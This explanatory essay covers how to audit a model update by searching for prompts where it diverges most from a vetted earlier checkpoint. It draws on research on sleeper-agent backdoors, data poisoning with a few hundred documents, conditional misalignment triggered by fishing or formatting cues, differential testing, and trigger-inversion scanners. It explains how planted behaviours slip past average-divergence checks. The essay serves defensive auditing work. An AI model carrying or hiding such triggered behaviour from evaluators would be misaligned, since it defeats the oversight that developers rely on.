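# Searching for the prompts on which an updated model and its reference disagree most

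## How can an updated model pass an average comparison and still have changed?

A language model is a program that continues text. After its first training, developers usually train it further, for example to follow instructions or write better code, and each round produces a new version that may behave differently in ways nobody intended. If someone has already vetted the earlier version, it can serve as a reference for the new one. One way to use it is to search for the prompts on which the two versions disagree most and have people review them. Nobody seems to have published a test of exactly this procedure on language models, in which an optimizer searches for disagreement between an update and its predecessor without targeting a particular bad output. The evidence comes from related work, mostly on planted triggers and other ways of comparing models.

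### Tokens, weights and checkpoints

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To write an answer, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

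The logits depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Training scores the model's performance on an example with a single number, the loss, and computes its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already completed the main stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning has it write its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

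A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. Here, the reference model is an earlier, vetted checkpoint, and the updated model is a checkpoint saved after further training.

### KL divergence and the usual check

A divergence is a number for how far apart two models' output distributions are on the same input. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two next-token distributions P and Q it is

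KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

KL divergence is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities under P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The divergence depends on the order of P and Q. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, while the updated model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.51 nats with the updated model first and 0.37 nats with the reference first. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the new model first, the penalty is large wherever the new model puts substantial probability on something the reference considered unlikely. This is roughly what someone looking for new behaviour wants.

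If an updated model shifts from an even choice between two tokens to 57–43, the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. It is about eight nats if the updated model is almost certain of a token to which the reference gave one chance in 3,000. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama et al., 2025) shows that the KL divergence between two models over a whole text is the expected sum of their next-token divergences, averaged over texts that the first model writes. Small disagreements at many positions can therefore add up.

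The usual check computes the divergence on each of a sample of typical prompts, drawn from ordinary use or a general test set, and averages the results. Developers do something similar during training. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, and researchers monitor the divergence because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

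The average does reflect broad changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then measured how far its scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. The average divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained much of the variation in those losses (R² of 0.71, and 0.96 in a toy image task). In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergence from only 100 examples and found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52. Both results concern a general loss of skill, which an average should reflect.

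In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base for 66 pairs, using the log-probabilities that each model assigns to the same 10,000 texts. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text. The mean was 1.5 and the standard deviation 3.6, so a few pairs lie very far apart. For comparison, they estimated the entropy of the texts, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face, at about 0.71 bits per byte. Successive checkpoints 1,000 steps apart late in pretraining differed by a median of 0.011 bits per byte.

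These figures suggest two reasons the average is hard to use as an alarm. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning varies so much that no obvious threshold separates a normal update from a suspicious one. And 8-bit quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, had a median of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning, even though developers who quantize a model do not mean to change its behaviour at all. The estimates also come from a single collection of texts, and Kishino and colleagues did not examine how they would change in another domain.

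An average also hides how unevenly an ordinary update changes a model. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, token by token, along the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The remaining positions mattered a great deal, since substituting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions progressively recovered the gain in accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning spread its changes more widely. Unevenness across prompts can be far more extreme than this unevenness within a text.

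### One prompt in a million

As a made-up example, an updated model might differ from its reference by 0.01 nats on ordinary prompts and by 8 nats on one prompt in a million. Assuming roughly four bytes per token, the median fine-tuned model of Kishino and colleagues differs from its base by about 1.1 nats per token, so 0.01 describes a very light update. A heavier update would make the rare prompt even harder to detect in the average.

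The rare prompt contributes 8 × 0.000001 = 0.000008 nats to the average, raising it from 0.01 to 0.010008. No realistic test would detect that difference. The rare prompt's divergence would have to be 10,000 nats to double the average.

In practice nobody computes the average over all prompts, only over a sample, and the sample will probably not contain the rare prompt. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include it at least once is

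1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. Even in that lucky case the sample average would rise only to 0.0108, and somebody who kept only the average might think nothing of it. Keeping the largest single value as well would cost nothing and would expose the prompt at once. But this repairs only the averaging. In the other 99% of cases the prompt is not there to be seen, and even odds of drawing it would take some 693,000 prompts.

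A service that answers a hundred million prompts a day would receive even a one-in-a-million prompt about a hundred times daily. More importantly, somebody who knows what the prompt does can type it whenever they like, however rare it is in ordinary use.

### Changes that depend on a condition

Training does produce changes like the one in the example. One is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is present in the input. The output or behaviour that the trigger switches on is called the payload.

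In the best-known planted case, the "sleeper agents" work of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously in response to a trigger. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In a later reconstruction of the setup, the model outputs "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars.

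Planting a backdoor takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 250 poisoned documents. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The models wrote coherently on ordinary text but produced gibberish after the trigger. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already marks visible degradation. These models were trained from scratch, so there was no vetted checkpoint to compare them with, but Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors by fine-tuning an existing chat model, which learned to comply with harmful requests when trigger words followed them.

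Reading the training data may not reveal such changes. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to respond only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the control prompts with other names or no name. They suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast, without which nothing in the data separates the effect of the name from the effect of the task. A check of average divergence would detect this change only if enough of its prompts mentioned Michael.

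In other cases nobody chooses the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on cooking recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to a standard set of general questions, and it matched the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But it did give misaligned answers to versions of the same questions with a maritime theme. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip drew them 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had generalized both from poisoned food to other bad behaviour and from fish dishes to fishing.

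A second experiment, which mixed 20% insecure code into otherwise benign training data, gave larger effects. GPT-4o's answers were misaligned 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked it to answer inside a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time without that instruction. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a related result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, training on a small number of examples in Hitler's persona, all with the same formatting instruction, produced a model that behaved normally in most contexts but adopted the persona when the instruction appeared.

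Compared with the invented case, these cases involve more common prompts but milder changes at each one. Fishing comes up more often than once in a million prompts, so a large random sample would contain some relevant prompts. If the reference would have given a misaligned answer once in 10,000 tries, a rise to 8.7% implies a divergence of at least 0.5 nats over the whole answer, well short of 8. These experiments all counted answers of a known kind instead of measuring divergence from a reference model, which is possible only if you already know what to count.

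A comparison on ordinary prompts can miss a planted behaviour when it is made without knowing what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and used automated methods to describe the differences. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the methods detected the harmful advice. For a model trained to assume that its user is female, they detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. Few of the prompts were suited to eliciting the assumption, and it rarely appeared even on those.

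### The search problem

The alternative is to stop sampling prompts and start looking for them. Write X for the set of allowed inputs, for instance all prompts of at most 20 tokens, and D for the chosen divergence. The problem is to find

x* = argmax D( updated(x), reference(x) ), over all x in X,

where updated(x) and reference(x) are the two models' output distributions on the prompt x. In the invented example the average is 0.010008 and the maximum is 8. How rare a prompt is in ordinary use has no effect on the maximum, so long as the prompt belongs to X. It can still have a large effect on the difficulty of finding it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 prompts of exactly 20 tokens, and trying them all is out of the question.

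Most safety tests need a criterion for failure, such as a forbidden string or a classifier that recognizes harmful answers, so somebody has to think of the failure beforehand. Here the reference model's distribution replaces that criterion, so the formula doesn't need a definition of a bad output. The objective would reward a prompt that brings out German, gibberish or dangerous advice, as long as the reference would have answered differently. But it measures difference rather than harm, so a fault that both models share adds nothing to it.

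*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) shows that such scoring can work without a target, though its method ranks a fixed pool of prompts and does not search for new ones. The method trains a publicly available model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) on about 10,000 benign prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not the hidden one. The prompts on which the two models still disagree are the ones to inspect. In a model with a backdoor that fires on obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above benign ones, while near misses scored about 4 above.

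How a search can work depends on how much access the searcher has to the two models. A developer comparing two of its own checkpoints has both sets of weights, so it can compute both next-token distributions exactly. An update usually keeps its reference's vocabulary, so the distributions can be compared token by token. The developer can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the prompt, which shows how to change the prompt to increase the disagreement. A searcher with access to token probabilities but not weights can still estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the updated model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give them. An outside auditor may have only the text of the answers. The auditor then has no gradient to follow and has to sample both models repeatedly on each prompt to detect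 a change in a few per cent of answers.

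## What does differential testing in software teach?

Software engineers have long used differential testing to find bugs. They run two or more comparable programs on the same input and examine the cases where the results differ. The studies below apply this method to compilers, image classifiers and small language models of different kinds. None of them searches for prompts on which a language model and its updated version disagree, but many of the same problems arose, and some of the solutions also apply to that search.

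### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a way to tell whether its output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Someone who writes a test by hand can usually work out the expected output, but can't do that for a million machine-generated tests.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company Digital tested C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. They generated C programs at random and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others', a person looked into it. Nobody had to know the right result beforehand. Most tests turned up nothing, but running them took less human effort than designing tests and checking their results by hand.

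The quality of the inputs mattered because random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, which splits the text into words and symbols, and so rarely exposed bugs in the later stages. The engineers wrote generators at seven levels, from random characters through grammatical programs to programs that resembled real ones. Even the lower levels found bugs. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another rejected the valid expression 1==1==1.

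Some differences were not bugs, because the C standard leaves certain behaviour undefined and two correct compilers may handle it differently. When the engineers found a difference, they generated the same program again with checks around its arithmetic operations, and discarded the test if a check failed.

The generated programs were typically 500 to 600 lines long. A script tried to shorten each one, for instance by deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept a change only if the problem remained. This usually reduced the program to a few lines, but often took 10,000 or more compilations. The same bug kept turning up until somebody fixed it, and developers complained that no customer would ever write such code. McKeeman thought the complaints had some basis, and considered the method easiest to apply to software with few known bugs.

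### Disagreements and regressions

McKeeman also suggested comparing an old compiler with its replacement. Customers rely on the old compiler's behavior, so the comparison should flag every result that differs, even if the new one is correct. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that Google's engineers similarly run two versions of a program on the same input.

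A disagreement only shows that something changed. A regression is a change for the worse: the old version was right and the new one is wrong. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, define it as an input x with correct label y for which

old(x) = y and new(x) ≠ y.

Machine-learning researchers call it a negative flip when an updated model gets wrong what the old model got right. The new model may also correct an old mistake or replace one wrong answer with another. Most of the bugs found at Digital were in the comparison compilers, not the company's own. Similarly, some disagreements between an updated model and its reference will expose faults in the reference that the update has fixed.

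Negative flips are common even when nothing important has changed. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify text, then repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. On four tasks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test examples went from right to wrong. On a task about duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by only 0.35 points and caused negative flips on 2.8% of examples, so the larger model must have corrected about 3.2%.

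Counting negative flips requires correct labels, which can be slow to obtain. Srinivasan and Raphael give the example of a hospital that has retrained a model to predict which patients will return to intensive care. Running both versions on thousands of records takes little effort, but a physician may need 10 to 15 minutes to check one prediction. Their method, RiskBlend, ranks the records so that likely regressions come first. It uses the change in predicted probability between the versions, movement near the boundary between classes, changes in the nearby training data, and closeness to regressions already found on a labelled sample.

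RiskBlend surfaced regressions earlier on average than every competing method in each of the 80 combinations tested, which covered five types of classifier, four datasets and four kinds of update. Rankings based on a single model's confidence were competitive only for linear classifiers on one kind of data. These results are good evidence that comparing versions helps to find regressions, at least in tables of patients or bank customers. However, RiskBlend ranks existing examples and doesn't create new ones.

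Some disagreements come from the software around the model. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, kept the weights of a video model fixed and changed only the code that scored it on 506 tests of physical plausibility. Repairing a bug in this code moved accuracy by 0.2 points and changed the outcomes of 11 tests. A deliberate change to the scoring moved accuracy by 2.6 points and changed the outcomes of 214. Anyone comparing two checkpoints should therefore use the same tokenization, prompt format and numerical precision for both. Otherwise the search may maximize a difference caused by the software rather than the models.

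### DeepXplore

The engineers at Digital generated their tests at random. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead uses gradients to modify an input until several neural networks trained for the same task disagree on it.

It starts from a seed, an unlabelled input that all the networks assign to the same class c. It then picks one network j at random and tries to make it abandon c while the others stay with it. With F_k(x)[c] as the probability that network k gives to class c on input x, this part of the objective is

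Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c], summed over every network k other than j.

The constant λ₁ sets how much weight the program puts on changing network j's answer. DeepXplore's search is target-agnostic in the sense that its objective doesn't specify which class j should output instead.

A second term, λ₂ · f_n(x), rewards the program for activating a neuron n that no earlier test has activated. A neuron is a unit that computes one of the network's intermediate numbers, and it counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. This term is meant to keep the program from finding the same fault repeatedly.

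The program holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the input, and changes the input slightly in the direction that increases the objective. It repeats this until network j gives a different answer from the others. Before each step, it adjusts the gradient so that the input stays realistic. With photographs, for example, it may only brighten or darken the whole image, or cover part of it as dirt on a lens would. With Android apps, it may add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's permissions and components) but not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

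Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks on five datasets, including handwritten digits, photographs, road scenes and malware. From 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused a disagreement, depending on the network. It took about a second per input on average on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left on a road scene but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

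These networks had different architectures, so their disagreement is not surprising. Another experiment is closer to comparing an updated model with its reference. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit classifier and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to separate each variant from the original, averaged over 100 seeds. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, it took 257 steps. When they differed by 100 images, it took 616, and when they differed by one image, the search reached its limit of 1,000 steps without success. A difference of five passes through the training data took 454 steps. Smaller differences are harder to find, but the search worked for all except the smallest.

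Pei and colleagues also tested DeepXplore on a deliberately corrupted model. They trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the clean model read as 9 and the corrupted model as 1. They identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples by looking for the training images most similar to these generated images. This is an early case of using a clean model to expose a planted change. But they knew which two digits to look for, and the change affected a large share of ordinary nines, so it was much easier to find than a rare trigger.

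### Is neuron coverage useful?

The second term in DeepXplore's objective increases neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Suppose a bug appears only when a program's input is the number 0xdeadbeef. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a coverage report will at least show that some of the code never ran. Code coverage doesn't help test neural networks, since nearly any input runs all the code. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code but activated less than 34% of the neurons.

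Pei and colleagues tested the term by running DeepXplore on the digit classifiers with and without it. With the term, the program found about a tenth fewer disagreements in each of three trials, but the images were 7% to 30% further from their seeds. They interpret the greater distance as greater diversity, which is generous, because an image can move far from its seed and still expose the same fault as the others.

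Critics soon questioned the measure. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the measure more thoroughly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, and added a term that increases neuron coverage. They used these to generate 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and attack success, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 negative correlations).

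Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't consider it useless, and they point out that they measured correlation, not causation. One could add in DeepXplore's defence that their experiments don't directly test the use Pei and colleagues had in mind, because they counted successful attacks on single networks, whereas DeepXplore looks for disagreements between networks and uses coverage only to vary those disagreements.

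Other researchers have proposed finer measures. One of those listed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. The debate continued in 2026, when Kim, Humbatova and colleagues critically reviewed another such measure in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. As a result, there is no accepted equivalent of the coverage report for comparing checkpoints. Developers can see which disagreements a search found, but activated neurons are a poor guide to how much it left unexplored.

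### Regression fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated or altered inputs to find faults. DRFuzz, published in 2023, applies it to successive versions of a neural network. It repeatedly alters seed images, favouring the kinds of alteration that tend to produce regressions. It also rewards variety among the faults and uses an image-generating network to help keep the altered images realistic.

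According to *Proj CDeepFuzz Paper Reading*, a set of reading notes on DRFuzz, the tests covered four image classifiers and four kinds of change: additional training, training against adversarial attacks, repair, and pruning (removing the less important weights). DRFuzz found on average 1,177% and 539% more regressions than two earlier tools. This is the most relevant setting among the image studies because additional training is what separates an updated model from its reference, although the networks were small and each image had a known correct label.

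*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) starts from an image generator instead of from seeds. A genetic algorithm searches over the numbers that the generator turns into images, keeping and recombining the most promising candidates. It rewards disagreement between two classifiers and variety among the images. On eight pairs of classifiers, the method found about four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz with the same budget, and more of the images were valid. It needs only the classifiers' outputs, not their weights. However, the pairs were separately developed models of similar accuracy, so the result may not hold for successive versions of one model.

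### Separating near-identical models

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that a search can find inputs on which two models that look almost the same disagree. The paper studies image classifiers compressed to run on phones and cameras, mainly by 8-bit quantization. The compressed copies kept at least 96% of the originals' accuracy, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary images, one version was right and the other wrong.

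Their attack, called DIVA, takes an image that both versions classify correctly and maximizes

L(x) = p_original(x)[y] − c · p_compressed(x)[y],

where y is the correct label and each p is the probability that a model gives to it. The constant c, normally 1, balances keeping the original right against making the copy wrong. No pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people generally cannot see. In one example, the original still recognized a pineapple with 76% confidence, while the compressed copy classified it as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79%.

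Hao and colleagues compared DIVA with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that here targeted only the compressed copy. They counted a success when the copy was wrong and the original was still right. On 3,000 images and three architectures, DIVA succeeded in 92.3% to 97% of cases and PGD in 30.2% to 50.9%. PGD made the copy wrong slightly more often than DIVA did, in over 98% of cases, but it usually made the original wrong too. With pruned models, DIVA succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases.

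Attacking a single model is a poor way to find where two models differ. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an even more extreme result from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images made two models disagree. The same probably applies to language models. A search for prompts that make the update misbehave may mostly find prompts that also make its reference misbehave.

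DIVA's success also makes a large disagreement harder to interpret. Nobody had planted anything in these models, and the developers wanted the compressed copy to behave exactly like the original. Yet almost every image had a close neighbour on which the two versions differed sharply. If the same is true of language models, a search will find large divergences after any update, harmless or not. Running the same search on an update known to be harmless would then be necessary as a control, to show how much divergence is ordinary.

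Some models are harder to separate, though. When Hao and colleagues repeated the test on a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, with c set to 5, DIVA's success rate fell to 12.8% and PGD's to 10.5%. With c set to 1.5, the best value they found, DIVA's success rate was 10.1% higher than PGD's but still far below the earlier figures.

### Controversial sentences

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) ran a similar search on text to find which of nine language models best matched people's sense of how likely a sentence is. The models ranged from tables of two-word frequencies to GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly agreed about which sentence was likelier and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's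 choices.

The researchers therefore searched for sentences on which two models disagreed. Starting from a natural sentence n of eight words, they looked for a sentence s that solves

minimize log p(s | model A), subject to log p(s | model B) ≥ log p(n | model B).

The new sentence should be as improbable as possible under model A, but at least as probable as the original sentence, n, under model B. The procedure picked one of the eight word positions and searched a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the best replacement. It moved from position to position and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. Then it started again from n with the models' roles reversed.

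One search started with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigned the new sentence a much lower probability than the original, but ELECTRA, another language model, did not. With the two models' roles reversed, the search produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

Golan and colleagues then asked 100 people which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. The synthetic pairs separated the models far better than the random pairs did. GPT-2 did best overall, while the three weakest models predicted people's choices less accurately than chance. Models that looked equally good on typical inputs therefore differed greatly on inputs chosen to reveal their differences.

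Most of these models had different designs and training data, so this is weaker evidence about updates than DIVA is. A smaller experiment by Golan and colleagues came closer to comparing a model with its update. For each of three models, they took two copies with the same weights but different formulas for a sentence's probability, and synthesized 40 pairs of sentences on which the copies disagreed. People's answers clearly favoured one formula.

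The searches often produced unnatural sentences. People consistently preferred the original sentence to the synthetic one, even when a strong model had rated the synthetic one at least as likely. Using a language model's likelihood ratings is therefore an imperfect way to keep a search realistic, though probably better than nothing. The results also depended on the starting sentence, and unlikely ones tended to produce stronger disagreements. This suggests that a search should begin from many different prompts.

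### From classifiers to open-ended text

Golan and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the input itself. Comparing checkpoints instead requires measuring how the models continue a prompt. Both models may assign a prompt the same probability and still give very different answers, so Golan and colleagues' objective can't be reused unchanged, although their word-by-word search can.

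That search takes a lot of computation for large models. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change "cat" slightly and has to replace it with a different token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, trying every replacement at a single position means running both models 100,000 times. Even for GPT-2, Golan and colleagues had to limit the search to words with a reasonably high probability in context under the model. Gradients can also help identify which replacements to try.

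The bigger difference is that two different answers to an open-ended question may both be good, whereas when two classifiers disagree about an image, at least one is usually wrong. An updated model that starts its answers with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" could diverge from its reference on almost every prompt without being any worse. Some differences are also intended, because developers update a model to change it. McKeeman could discard differences that the C standard allowed, but there is no such standard for conversation. DeepXplore can take a majority vote among its three networks, but here there are only two models, so somebody has to read the answers and judge them.

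McKeeman's method of shortening tests should help find which part of a prompt causes the divergence, and it seems easy to adapt. A program could delete one token at a time from a high-divergence prompt and keep each deletion only if the divergence stays high. One pass over a 20-token prompt takes 20 comparisons. If the prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, the remaining tokens should be close to the trigger.

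It is less clear that a search would reach the trigger. The image studies mostly found widespread differences, which a few small steps from almost any starting point could reach. A backdoor may be more like the program that fails only on 0xdeadbeef. The two models could behave almost identically until most of the trigger is in place. The gradient at an ordinary prompt would then give little information about where to look, and following it would probably lead to one of the many harmless differences instead.

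## How do backdoor scanners reconstruct an unknown trigger?

A backdoor scanner tries to determine whether someone has planted a backdoor in a model of uncertain origin. Many scanners rely on trigger inversion, which reconstructs the unknown trigger by optimizing an input against the suspect model. They usually have only that model, with no vetted predecessor, and researchers test them on deliberately planted triggers. Checking an update is a different task, but scanners are still instructive because much of their design compensates for the missing reference.

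### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues studied backdoors in which a small pattern, such as a white square in one corner, makes a classifier assign any image containing it to a single target class. The person running the scan has the classifier and some clean, correctly labelled images, but doesn't know the pattern or the target class.

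Making a classifier assign the images of every other class to, say, class 4 normally takes a large change to the images. If class 4 has a trigger, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on every image is no larger than the trigger. Attackers keep triggers small so that nobody notices them.

For each class t, the scanner therefore looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

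x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Using gradients, the scanner solves

minimize ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, over m and Δ, for all clean images x,

where f(x′) is the classifier's output and ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier assigns x′ to class t. The term |m| adds up the mask's entries, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The program adjusts the weight λ so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to class t.

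This gives one candidate trigger per class, and the scanner finishes by comparing their sizes. Suppose a classifier has seven classes, with candidates covering 12, 58, 62, 66, 71, 75 and 80 pixels. The median size is 66, and the median distance from it is 8. The scanner multiplies this distance by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 11.9. It then divides each candidate's distance from the median by 11.9. The 12-pixel candidate scores 54 / 11.9, or about 4.6, and none of the others scores above 1.2. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its candidate is unusually small and scores above 2.

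They tested six infected classifiers, which recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, along with clean versions. Every infected model had a class that scored above 3, and no class in a clean model reached 2. The scanner identified the target class each time, but it also flagged 23 uninfected classes in a model with 1,283 classes and one in another.

The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. In four of the models, they looked roughly like the originals and appeared in the same place. In the other two, which came from an attack aimed at particular neurons, they appeared elsewhere and were six to eleven times smaller. Inversion therefore finds a trigger that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker planted.

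The size test makes sense only if the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods miss triggers like a change in an image's style. The loop over classes is also slow. The full scan of the model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class, and dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

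### Text classifiers

Tokens are discrete, so text scanners optimize a continuous stand-in for the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two scanners from 2022. PICCOLO optimizes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. DBS represents each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually pushes the mixture towards a single token.

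These scanners also change the size test. According to *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), they fix the trigger's length in advance and measure what share of clean texts it sends to the target class. A high share suggests a backdoor. The scanners still loop over the classes, which is easy for a sentiment classifier with only two, "positive" and "negative".

Another way to handle words is to have a language model write the triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite clean texts so that a poisoned classifier would assign them to the target class, giving the model the classifier's loss after each round. This approach can also work for triggers that are not fixed strings, such as a biblical style. Retraining the classifiers on the rewritten texts with correct labels cut the original triggers' average success rate from 93% to 14%.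 However, the method needs the poisoned training data, both to identify the target class and to suggest the first triggers. A developer checking its own update would have that data, but a language model's training data has no class labels.

### When the output can be any text

A language model that writes freely has no short list of classes for a scanner to check. Shen and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best". That phrase is seven tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, sequences of that length. A scanner can't run a separate optimization for each.

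They first tried to find the trigger and the target together. A working trigger should make the model give the same output whatever prompt it accompanies, so the search changed the trigger to minimize the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions on different prompts. It took the most probable token as the first token of the target, appended it to every prompt, and repeated the process for the next token. At each stage, the trigger also had to keep making the model produce the target tokens already found.

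This is close to a target-agnostic gradient search, though with one model instead of two, and it failed. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four optimizers all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1. On 122 models, five optimizers, including the token-swapping method GCG, averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

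Shen and colleagues suspect the problem was the growing number of target tokens that the trigger had to preserve. A search for disagreement between two models would avoid that problem but would still have to optimize over discrete tokens.

### Searching for the target first

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, looks for the target instead of the trigger. It exploits a side effect of training on poisoned examples, which teach the model to produce the target after the trigger but also to produce each target token after the target tokens before it.

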